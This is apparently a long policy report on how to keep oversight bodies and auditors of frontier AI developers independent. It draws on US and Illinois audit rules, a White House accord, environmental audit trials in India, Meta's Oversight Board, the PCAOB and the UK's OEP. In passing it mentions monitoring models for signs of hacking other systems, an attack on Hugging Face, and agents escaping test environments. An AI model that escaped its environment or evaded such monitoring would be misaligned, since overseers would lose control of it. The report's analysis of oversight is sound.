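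Penalties would also be higher. A developer that broke the bill's transparency and audit rules could face a penalty of $1 million a day, or $42 million for the six weeks of early use in the example. In Illinois the maximum would be $1 million if the court treated the episode as a single first violation. A federal court could also order the developer to comply. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An elected government would then decide whether to use the verifier's evidence.

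None of this would happen quickly. If Congress passed the July text on 1 March 2027, annual audits would start by March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to write its licensing rules. If it licensed the first available verifier in January 2028, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

### Whose standard the auditor applies

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the rules in its own framework. This makes the job manageable, because the auditor can look up whether the framework requires, for example, a test before wide use. It also makes the result easier to defend in court. Skadden notes that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Auditors already know how to check conduct against written commitments.

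The drawback is that a developer can pass the audit by promising very little. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, but sets no maximum level of risk. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example could delete its promise about testing and get a clean report the following year, even if it kept giving staff untested models.

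Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer with inadequate rules would fail even if it followed them perfectly.

But that standard requires the verifier to estimate numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the verifier puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. The verifier would also be deciding how much danger the public should accept, which is a lot to leave to a private firm.

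The bill partly addresses this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments. The department could use them to define how much risk is acceptable and how to estimate it, leaving verifiers to do the measuring. Without such rules, the Illinois approach may be more reliable in practice, even though it catches less.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long and has no legal force. It describes four layers of control, according to the National Law Review.

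1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, for example for signs that they might hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the corrections.

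The fourth layer is useful because an auditor's warning would reach directors even if managers preferred to ignore it. But the accord doesn't specify how the committee should respond to a serious problem. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for their work. It doesn't require companies to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

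The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to discuss dates. CNA (2026) reports what the White House announced afterwards.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor; announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place; "aim to" hold a first meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

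The auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor that starts in December will have no agreed minimum standard to apply, though it could use the time to examine the company's systems or advise on the standards. But if it advised on the standards, it would later have to judge controls it had helped to design. California's AB 1405 would forbid such an audit once its rules apply.

The wording on the board committee is weaker than the rest, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting hasn't broken its commitment if the meeting takes place in March. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, so it may not count as a committee of the company's own board.

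CNA's report on the White House statement names no auditors or committee members. The first deadline was still four weeks away, so this doesn't mean the companies were late. But until they name their auditors, outsiders can't check whether an auditor also sells the company consulting services, or whether it has anyone who understands frontier models.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An annual audit would probably have missed the chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came only two months after the first warning signs. The licensed verifier in the federal bill might not have had a report due in those two months either.

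Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap: outsiders who work inside the company and can follow its safety work as it happens. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In June, about three weeks before the attack, an embedded evaluator could have asked why OpenAI was continuing the evaluations.

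How much the evaluators achieve will depend on the terms they work under. They need to see internal test results without asking for each one, and to attend the meetings where managers decide whether to continue a risky test. If they may speak only to the safety team, they are in effect extra members of it. They also need to be able to go straight to people with the power to act, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees, when managers don't listen.

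Embedded evaluators who share an office with a team for a year tend to adopt its view of what is normal. The company could limit this by having the evaluators' own employer rotate them every few months. An auditor from a different organisation could also review the evaluators' work each year.

Both pledges are voluntary, like the accord. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise on safeguards in February. OpenAI's matching pledge removes part of that excuse, but only while both companies keep their pledges.

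### Can the government punish a broken pledge?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord may have more force than it seems to. The companies made their commitments publicly, so the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could step in if they broke them. A company that tells customers an independent auditor checks its models, when none does, is an obvious target. Cato likes this arrangement because companies stay free to choose their auditors and the government doesn't have to license anyone.

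The argument works best for promises that are plainly true or false. If a company falsely announced on 31 December that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could prove it with little more than the company's records. But the announcement would still be accurate if the company had hired a weak auditor and given it only two days with the files. The accord promises "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are robust.

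Cato also points out that a new developer that never signed the accord can't be accused of breaking a commitment to it. Courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry standard that applies to everyone, but that would take years of litigation. It is also unclear what the sanctions would be, or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from the government. Cato worries most that this vagueness leaves officials free to punish companies they dislike, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

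The opposite risk, that the FTC won't act, seems at least as likely. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the administration's "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates federal AI policy. He would have to decide whether to accuse companies of breaking an agreement that the president signed and praised. He might do so after a scandal, but probably not over a missed meeting or a thin audit. State attorneys general, who don't answer to the president, could bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

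Illinois has a simpler solution in its Act, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general therefore doesn't have to use an advertising law to bring a case over a broken safety promise. However, the prohibition covers only the framework, so a developer that wanted it to cover its promises under the accord would have to write the accord's four layers into its framework.

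### How an audit mandate fails

An audit can find a real problem and still make no difference. In the Illinois example, the finding was that 2,000 engineers had used an untested model for six weeks. The table shows what would happen to that finding under four weak mandates.

| Weakness in the mandate | What becomes of the finding | A clause that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can change auditors freely | It drops the auditor after a year, and the next one calls early use a minor matter | The auditor serves for three years, and the developer publishes its reasons for ending the contract early |
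| The criteria are narrow | The developer deletes the promise about testing, and the next audit finds nothing wrong | The auditor also reports whether any change to the framework made it weaker |
| The findings are secret | The public reads only that there was "a procedural deviation" | The auditor sends the full report to a public authority on the day the developer gets it |
| Nothing follows from a bad report | The developer publishes the report, pays any penalty and carries on | The developer corrects the problem within 60 days or explains itself to a body that can restrict the model |

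An auditor chosen by the company can still carry out a meaningful review, according to the National Law Review, if there are safeguards on its independence and the scope of its work. Very few firms may be able to do the job, so a government might end up choosing the same ones. The greater danger is that a company will keep replacing auditors until it finds a lenient one. Listed companies in the United States already have to disclose when they change their financial auditor, and AI developers could do the same.

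Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a full report might show an attacker how to steal a model or get around its safeguards. The Illinois Act lets developers redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. Redaction is reasonable in the public copy but makes much less sense in the copy sent to the attorney general, who can keep the details confidential and needs them to decide whether to sue.

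The Illinois penalties are too small to matter to the largest developers. A company that earns $500 million by releasing a model a month early makes back a $1 million fine in about an hour and a half. Bad publicity may hurt more, particularly if customers or insurers read the reports. But a developer under pressure from its rivals may accept some to release its model first.

A better remedy is to connect the auditor to someone who can act. Illinois could let its attorney general ask a court for a temporary halt when an audit finds a serious deviation. A company could do something similar without a new law by promising that a bad report will automatically suspend wider use of the model until an outside body approves the correction. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, so the company would only need to have its auditor report directly to the committee.

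## Protecting the body from the companies it oversees

In Illinois, a developer can lawfully drop its auditor the year after the auditor reports a broken promise. Developers can also lawfully weaken other oversight bodies by delaying their money, helping choose friendly members, declining to renew difficult ones, answering questions slowly, hiring away the best staff or rewriting the charter. Founders can make all of this harder, but the safeguards take money and time, and some also protect a body that has gone wrong.

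### Money and the trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects an auditor's honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to commission environmental audits from private firms, which they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system worked like this:

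1. Each plant got an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant couldn't reward a good result or hold back payment for a bad one.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues found that, under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. The reported readings tended to fall just below the limit, which suggests invented numbers more than careless measurement.

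Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a pollution reading that was actually over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. This modest fall came from changing the auditors' incentives while the pollution limits stayed the same.

The lesson about hiring also applies to AI, where an auditor with six possible clients has even more reason to keep each of them happy than one with hundreds. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the lack of government licensing in the White House accord, but random assignment doesn't require licensing either. The signatories could agree on a list of competent auditors and have someone else assign them at random.

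Other parts of the trial are harder to copy for AI. Because there are very few qualified auditors, a random draw would often pick the same one, and every auditor would still depend on the same few companies. Spot checks would also be less conclusive. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but two good teams may disagree about whether a model would help an attacker. Repeating a test would expose invented results but not poor judgement. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, so an honest report had consequences that an unfavourable AI audit may not have. Because the trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, a developer that adopts only the central pool shouldn't expect the full effect.

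Credit ratings are a less encouraging precedent. A bond's issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates the bond, and can try another if it expects a poor grade. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and says it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

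Reputation did not do enough to discipline rating agencies, even though investors could compare their grades with later defaults. It will probably do even less to discipline AI auditors. The disasters they are supposed to prevent are rare, so a lenient auditor could keep a clean record for years.

### The Oversight Board's trust

Meta pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it can't take back what it has paid in. The Board can therefore overrule Meta without putting its salaries at immediate risk.

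An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but doesn't guarantee further contributions, so a developer's influence over the body it funds grows as the trust runs down. Meta is still the Oversight Board's only contributor, according to a founding member who wrote in Just Security. She says this hasn't compromised the Board's independence but calls it a vulnerability. How long a body could survive without its developer depends mainly on how much the developer pays in advance.

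| Arrangement | Paid at the start | How long the body lasts if payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | $40 million | Up to one year |
| Reserve of five years' costs, topped up every year | $200 million | About five years |
| Endowment that pays out 4% a year | $1 billion | Indefinitely, if investments keep pace with costs |

A billion dollars is a lot for a body with perhaps a hundred staff, but only about 1.2% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. The drawback is that the developer would have to keep supporting the body even if it did poor work. A five-year reserve seems a better compromise for an untested body. The body should publish how many years of costs its reserve covers, because a fall in that figure is the clearest warning that the developer is gaining influence. Another warning sign is a budget negotiation that coincides with a big decision.

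### Who appoints the members and who can remove them

Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and then, together with them, the other early members. The Board now does its own recruiting. Under the Board's charter, the trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Members can serve at most three terms of three years each, so someone who joined in 2020 could stay until 2029.

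The developer can hardly avoid making the first appointments, since a body with no members can't recruit any. But its influence can outlast those appointments if the people it picked choose their successors. Even without the developer's influence, members tend to choose people like themselves. The Just Security essay acknowledges that the Board still has too many lawyers and too few members from outside North America and Europe. It proposes opening nominations to a global pool and documenting them, while leaving the selection to the body.

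Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause, and criticise the one-year terms at Anthropic's trust. Staggered terms slow any attempt to take over a body. If nine members serve six years each and three seats come up every two years, a developer that managed to influence every appointment would need two rounds to get a majority, which would take between two and four years. With one-year terms, it could get a majority in twelve months. However, long terms also keep a poor appointee in place for longer.

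A renewable term also gives members a reason to please whoever decides whether to renew it. A single six-year term removes that temptation, though the body loses experienced people sooner.

None of this guarantees that members stay independent after they join. Public governors are the majority at FINRA, but the Council on Foreign Relations article still reports concern about "composition drift", in which those governors' interests change until the board pays less attention to the public. For example, a professor may start consulting for a developer or invest in one. Founders can make members declare their interests every year and give up their seats if a serious conflict arises. They should also limit shared directorships, such as those at OpenAI, where most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

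Outsiders can look for members who leave early without explanation, or for a pattern of members not being reappointed after voting against the developer. An empty seat can help a developer as much as a friendly member does if it removes a vote.

### Protection from dismissal in American law

In 2024, Caputo held up the Federal Reserve as an example to AI companies. Its leaders are hard to dismiss, and its income comes from interest on government securities, so it doesn't rely on Congress for its budget. Caputo proposed similar protections for the safety teams inside OpenAI. The board would ratify their appointments, management couldn't remove them at will, and their pay would come from a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth. He also noted that OpenAI's safety advisory group changed its members every year, which left them little time to gain experience.

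The law on those agencies has since changed. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman describes how President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. Lower courts reinstated her under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected some regulators from dismissal. In 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision, holding that an agency with executive power must answer to the president, so protecting its leaders from removal is unconstitutional. The Fed may be an exception, because the Court called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in a May 2025 order.

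The ruling doesn't stop a company from promising, in a charter or contract, not to dismiss the members of an outside body. Caputo's advice to companies therefore still applies, even though his main examples have lost much of their protection. The position would be less certain for a private body to which a statute gave real power over developers, because a court might decide that its leaders were exercising executive power too.

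Freedman sees the ruling as a reason to use private verifiers, which his organisation, Fathom, promotes. Accredited testers would measure what models can do, and the government would decide how to respond. He adds that tenure was always partly an illusion, because a commissioner who defied a president could suffer in other ways. AI companies can also influence a member whom nobody can dismiss, because that member may still hope for a job, a research grant or early access to a model.

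His own design has a similar weakness. The testers would report to a federal centre whose leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, and a tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Someone has to decide when that has happened, and an official who disliked a tester's findings could use accreditation to punish it, just as a developer could by withholding a contract. The statute should set out the grounds for withdrawing accreditation, and the tester should be able to challenge the decision in court before it takes effect.

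### Information and staff

A developer that can't dismiss the body's members can still withhold information from them. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a single multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased internal models, which would have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that closed its systems to the evaluators would then be in breach of contract, whereas today it can decline their next request.

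A body that saw every leading developer's models before release would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the same article. It would need secure buildings, vetted staff and strict limits on who sees what, which would make it slower and more expensive.

A government can also use secrecy to control the body. If officials can classify any finding that worries them, the public may hear very little. The article recommends settling the rules before there is anything to classify. Ratings would be public, findings would go to the developer in confidence, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats to help design tests, but the government wouldn't write the tests.

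A body can record what share of its requests the developer answers in full and on time. It should worry if that share falls, or if it learns of a serious incident from the press, as the European Commission did this year.

Staff are harder to protect than information because nobody can permanently bar talented people from changing jobs. Most people who can test frontier models already work for the companies that build them, and an evaluator who hopes to join one may avoid upsetting it. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes making evaluation a profession with stable careers and its own conflict-of-interest rules. Scholarships in return for a period of service could help with recruitment, as they have for American intelligence agencies, which also can't match private pay.

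A waiting period before staff may join a developer they have assessed would also help, but the body would probably have to pay them during it. If ten people left each year and each received $500,000 for a year's wait, that would add $5 million to the annual budget. The expense would be worthwhile to avoid having a model approved by someone who was negotiating a salary with its developer.

Developers can also lend engineers to the body. This is reasonable for building shared test equipment, and the article encourages it. But loaned engineers are a poor choice for deciding whether a model passed, because they will return to their employer. If most of the people who understand the tests are on loan, the body has already lost much of its independence.

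### Changing the charter, or working around it

Rewriting the charter is the most direct way to weaken a body, and the one its members are most likely to notice. The main safeguard is to require the body's consent to any change in its powers. Anthropic's shareholders can override its trust, so the trust's protection depends on how large a majority they need. Founders could also require a waiting period, such as 90 days, between publishing an amendment and applying it, or require notice to a public official, as OpenAI's agreements do.

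A strict amendment rule makes honest mistakes hard to fix. For example, a charter for AI written in 2023 would probably have said little about agents escaping from test environments. One way to address this is to make the body's authority easy to expand and hard to reduce.

Developers can often escape oversight without amending the charter, by moving risky work to a subsidiary it doesn't mention or launching a kind of product it doesn't list. Meta didn't have to change the Oversight Board's charter to keep its chatbot out of the Board's reach. Yoshino and Lemos ask for a duty to act and a defined remit that can adapt to a company's changing challenges. A charter could provide such a remit by covering every company under the developer's control and describing activities instead of products. A phrase such as "any system that can run code outside a test environment" will last longer than a list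 of model names. But a broad description could let the body expand into ordinary business decisions, so an arbitrator should settle disputes about its reach.

If the body has the same powers on paper but covers a smaller part of the developer's work every year, the charter needs revising.

### Where the design advice differs

Much of the published advice comes from people with a stake in one model. Yoshino, Lemos and Suzanne Nossel are all members of Meta's Oversight Board, which would gain standing if AI companies copied it, though Yoshino and Lemos call it a work in progress that is far from perfect. The Council on Foreign Relations article has different authors, including former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and the national standards institute. Their background may explain why they focus so much on secrets and measurement.

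| | Yoshino and Lemos | Founding member in Just Security | Council on Foreign Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Irrevocable funding | An industry-wide fund, or another source that doesn't depend on one company | No industry money for safety specifications; industry money for shared testing tools |
| Members | The body controls its own membership | Open nominations, and the body selects | Reserved seats for allied governments and public interest groups |
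| Main task | Binding decisions with published reasons, and recommendations the company must answer | Binding decisions, and guidance before harm occurs | Evaluation of models by institutions that serve the public interest |
| Access to models | No specific condition | No specific condition | Guaranteed in the same agreement as the money |

In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) also draws on her time at the Board to assess what AI oversight would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Irrevocable funding and protected terms work in a similar way, because a developer has to accept them before it wants to escape them. Yoshino and Lemos also cite Nossel's earlier criticism that nobody can enforce the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and that it doesn't recognise the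 rights of Claude's users. Most discussions of independence leave out users' rights, even though a body can be independent of a company and still have no duty to hear people the company has harmed.

The largest difference concerns money. Yoshino and Lemos accept company money if the company can't take it back. The founding member would spread the cost across the industry, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for wider internet access. That would stop one developer from threatening to leave, but developers also share interests, such as cheap tests and generous limits.

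The Council on Foreign Relations article deals with this by dividing the work. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, would run the evaluations.

The divided plan is probably the best of the three ideas for a body that covers many developers, because writing specifications is fairly cheap. Thirty experts at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which governments and charities could afford, whereas large-scale testing might cost far more. The plan also partly answers Ramos's objection, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, that a body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed would give companies too much influence over its financing and organisation. She doesn't think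 companies that profit from AI should decide alone how much risk society accepts. Under this plan, the companies would pay for the measuring equipment but not for setting the limit.

An oversight body may struggle to find neutral funding. Governments have their own reasons to favour or punish AI companies, and some wealthy donors hold shares in them. Combining several sources would be safer, with each limited to perhaps a fifth of the budget.

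The advice from Board members leaves out access, perhaps because the Board mostly judges posts that its members can see for themselves, which a body judging unreleased models can't do. The Council on Foreign Relations article says much less about who can make a company act on a bad result. Miranda Bogen of CDT, one of the organisations the article would ask to run evaluations, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A founder could take the funding and access rules from the Council on Foreign Relations article and the binding decisions from the Board members' advice.

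### A body that nobody can correct

A body with every safeguard has money for years, picks its own members, sees everything and can block changes to its charter, so it may be hard to stop if it makes a serious mistake. Its members might hold back a useful medical model out of excessive caution, favour one developer over another, or just stop doing much work. Anthropic's designers gave this risk as a reason for keeping an override over the trust. Caputo, who favours independence, accepts that it causes friction and takes resources away from delivering AI's benefits. The Supreme Court's view that officials with executive power must answer to an elected president rests on a similar worry, and nobody elects the members of a private body.

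The objection is serious, but answering it doesn't require giving the developer back its control over the body's money and jobs. Someone can correct a decision without being able to punish the people who made it. An appeals court, for example, can reverse a judge's ruling but can't cut the judge's salary. Founders have four main tools for protecting the body.

A fixed term eventually removes a bad member without anyone having to prove misconduct. For cases that can't wait, such as a member who sells confidential information, an outside panel could order removal on grounds listed in the charter. The developer could bring a complaint, but the panel would decide it.

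Every three years, reviewers could examine the body's speed, costs and reasoning and publish their findings. Neither the developer nor the body would choose the reviewers alone. The reviewers shouldn't be able to reverse individual decisions, because parties unhappy with a decision would then lobby them.

A developer could appeal a decision to an arbitrator if the body exceeded its charter, followed an unfair procedure or got an important fact wrong. Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable shouldn't be grounds for appeal, because the arbitrator would then be doing the body's job. A halt to a release should stay in place until the arbitrator rules, so the deadline for ruling has to be short.

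*Expiry.* The body's powers could lapse after, say, seven years unless somebody renews them. This is the riskiest of the four. If renewal needs the developer's consent, members will become more careful about annoying the developer as the date approaches. Letting individual rules expire would be better. A test standard could lapse after two years unless the body adopts it again, which would force the body to drop tests that newer models have made useless. The body itself would continue unless its members and an outside reviewer agreed to end it.

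How much correction a body needs depends on what it can do. An auditor that only publishes findings needs little more than a right of reply for the developer. A trust that chooses most of a company's directors can do lasting damage, so it needs regular outside review and clear grounds for removing trustees.

Appeals also tend to favour the developer, because it is usually the only party entitled to bring one. It will challenge decisions that are too strict but not those that are too lenient, so over the years the body will learn that only strict decisions are appealed. A charter can offset this by letting someone else appeal when the body approves a model or closes a complaint. A state attorney general would be a sensible choice, as would the reviewers, though they would need access to the confidential file.

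## Founding the body in stages before it takes decisions

When a developer announces an oversight body, the body does not yet have a charter, money or members to protect it. The developer keeps training models and closing accounts while the founders put these in place. Meta's Oversight Board issued its first decisions more than two years after it was announced.

### The order of the stages

The table gives a workable order for founding the body. A founder who skips a condition usually has to deal with it when the body is already handling cases.

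| Stage | Condition to meet before moving on |
|---|---|
| 1. Announcement | The founder has named a starting date and someone to hold the power until then |
| 2. Consultation | The founder has published the main objections and an answer to each |
| 3. Charter | The developer has signed it, and a court or arbitrator can enforce it |
| 4. Legal entity and funds | Several years' money is in an account that the developer can't draw on |
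| 5. First members | Enough members for a panel have accepted and passed background checks |
| 6. Procedures and staff | Staff can receive an appeal, obtain the file and keep it secure |
| 7. Trial cases without effect | Separate panels usually reach the same result from the same file, and the developer has supplied full files |
| 8. First binding decision | The developer has carried it out on time |
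| 9. Review | Outside reviewers have published their findings, and the founders have fixed the faults in the charter |
| 10. Handover of appointments | People whom the developer didn't choose now select new members |

The founders secure funding before they appoint members because unpaid members depend on the developer's goodwill. They also write the charter first, since a developer that knows who will judge it may bargain over clauses with those people in mind. Appointing members before writing the charter would have an advantage too, because the people who have to apply the rules are likely to notice which ones won't work. The founders can get most of both advantages by setting the limits of the body's authority before they appoint members, then letting the members decide daily procedures.

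Consultation is much less useful after the charter is signed, because every change then needs the signatories' consent. Trial cases should come just before the panel gains its power, when its mistakes can't yet cause anyone to lose an account.

### Meta's Oversight Board: 26 months

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), announced the Board in November 2018. MobileSyrup's *Facebook to establish independent content appeals body* (2018) reported that he planned pilot projects for the first half of 2019. He wanted the Board in place by the end of that year, according to iNFOnews' *The Latest*.

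| Date | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2018 | Zuckerberg announces the plan | 0 |
| 28 January 2019 | Facebook publishes a draft charter | 2 |
| June 2019 | Facebook publishes the results of its consultation | 7 |
| September 2019 | Facebook publishes the final charter | 10 |
| December 2019 | Facebook sets up the trust and commits $130 million | 13 |
| May 2020 | The first 20 members join | 18 |
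| 22 October 2020 | The Board starts to accept cases | 23 |
| 1 December 2020 | The Board announces its first cases | 24 |
| 28 January 2021 | The Board publishes its first five decisions | 26 |

The draft charter left basic questions open, such as who would sit on the Board, and Facebook planned to spend six months on them, according to Fortune's *Facebook Is Creating an Independent Board to Help With Tough Calls* (2019). *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions*, by Facebook's director of governance (Harris, 2019), reports six workshops and 22 roundtables with more than 650 people from 88 countries. People repeatedly told Facebook to make the Board independent, and the company presented the trust that would fund the Board as one of its answers. Facebook committed the money, which was meant to last about six years, before the Board had any members.

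Choosing the members took longer than planned. *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (Harris, 2019) explained that Facebook had hoped to name them by the end of 2019 but wanted more time to consider the many candidates people were still suggesting. TheWrap's *Facebook Oversight Board Will Launch by Mid-October* dates the appointments to May 2020, about eight months after the charter.

Facebook drafted the bylaws before the Board existed, and said in 2019 that "ultimately the board alone" would be able to change them. The bylaws now in force let Meta amend some parts itself. Founders who make a promise like this should write it into the charter, where more than one party must agree to a change. The trust agreement also changed twice in 2020, before the Board had decided any case. Such early changes are a reason to keep amendments fairly easy during the founding period, as long as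 the founder publishes them, as Facebook did.

Zuckerberg's pilot projects don't appear in Harris's summary of the year's work. The Board tested its appeals software in September 2020, according to The Washington Times (2020), but a software test can't show whether two panels would reach the same decision on the same case.

When the Board opened, it had only part of its planned remit. Users could appeal Facebook's removal of their posts, but they had to wait a few more months to challenge posts it had left up, as Law Street Media's *Facebook Announces Its Oversight Board Is Now Accepting Cases* reported. Even so, more than 20,000 cases had arrived by 1 December, according to Oversight Board (2020). In its first five decisions, the Board overturned Facebook four times and made nine policy recommendations. These decisions showed that the new members were willing to disagree with the company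 that had helped to choose them, though five hard cases can't show how often Facebook was wrong.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board: no power until ready

After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* established the board on 30 July 2002 but withheld its powers until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found it ready. The founding had five steps.

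1. The SEC planned the new body until it had members.
2. Within 90 days of the law, the SEC had to appoint five full-time members.
3. The members hired staff, proposed rules and adopted the first auditing standards.
4. Within 270 days of the law, the SEC had to determine that the PCAOB was properly organised and able to do its work, including enforcement.
5. From 180 days after that finding, only registered firms could audit listed companies.

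The SEC, rather than the PCAOB or the accounting firms, decided whether the PCAOB was ready. A firm that disliked inspections therefore couldn't postpone them by complaining that the inspectors were inexperienced. The weakness is that the section on readiness doesn't specify what would happen if the SEC found the PCAOB unready on day 270.

The second step went badly. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, the SEC received almost 450 names for the five seats. Its chairman, Harvey Pitt, wanted Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, but Volcker didn't want a full-time job. Pitt then approached John Biggs, a former pension executive known as a shareholder activist. Some Republican lawmakers and other commissioners preferred William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA. On 25 October, three days before the deadline, the commissioners appointed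 Webster by three votes to two and left the full background checks for later.

Six days after the vote, The New York Times reported that Webster had chaired the audit committee of a small company facing fraud charges. The SEC's chief accountant, Robert Herdman, had learned more about that company on the morning of the vote but hadn't told the commissioners. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, Herdman thought the information didn't affect Webster's suitability, partly because of Webster's reputation and partly because further checks were still to come. Pitt, Herdman and Webster had resigned by mid-November, though an investigation eventually cleared Webster of wrongdoing.

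The short deadline was part of the problem, but GAO also found that the commissioners had never agreed on a selection process, or on criteria more detailed than the general ones in the law. GAO recorded when it closed its recommendations that the SEC had since required a completed background investigation before appointing a chair.

The other four members started work before their appointments formally began. They paid routine expenses themselves until a $20 million advance arrived from the Treasury, and one of them, Charles Niemeier, signed an office lease before the funding was in place. This probably kept the founding on schedule, but founders shouldn't rely on members doing the same, because a member who owes rent on the body's behalf will find it hard to refuse whoever controls the money.

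On 25 April 2003, one day before the deadline, the SEC announced that the PCAOB was ready, with Niemeier as acting chairman (SEC, 2003). But the SEC didn't approve the PCAOB's registration rules and bylaws until July, or its budget until August. The PCAOB temporarily adopted the accounting profession's own auditing standards (Federal Register, 2003). The people it was supposed to oversee had written these standards, but the alternative was to have none, and the PCAOB announced that it would review each of them.

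By September, less than 14 months after the law, the PCAOB had 84 professional staff and had approved its first 38 registrations, according to PCAOB testimony to the Senate. It got its legal powers all at once but phased in inspections, the most demanding of them. The four largest accounting firms agreed to limited inspections that year, before they had to register. Regular inspections were due to start in 2004, with smaller firms phased in over three years.

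### The UK Office for Environmental Protection: an interim body inside a ministry

The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) checks whether public authorities, including ministers, obey environmental law. The European Commission did this for Britain before Brexit. When the Commission's role ended, Parliament had not yet passed the bill that would create the OEP, so the government filled the gap with two temporary arrangements.

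The first was a secretariat inside the environment ministry, Defra, which received complaints and made initial assessments from January 2021, according to Defra's *Environment watchdog online complaint system goes live* (2021). An Interim OEP replaced it on 1 July, with a chair, Glenys Stacey, and £8 million for the financial year. OEP's *Terms of Reference for an Interim Office for Environmental Protection* (2021) sets out what this body could do:

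- receive complaints and gather information about them
- warn ministers about urgent complaints
- advise ministers and report on the government's 25-year environment plan
- draft the policies that the permanent office would need.

The interim body could not open a formal investigation, take enforcement action or finally adopt any policy that the law reserved for the permanent office. Its staff were still Defra civil servants, and the law treated its acts as the minister's own. Defra promised not to supervise the content of its reports and advice, but if they disagreed about the arrangement, Defra's most senior official would make the final decision, even though the permanent office was going to oversee Defra.

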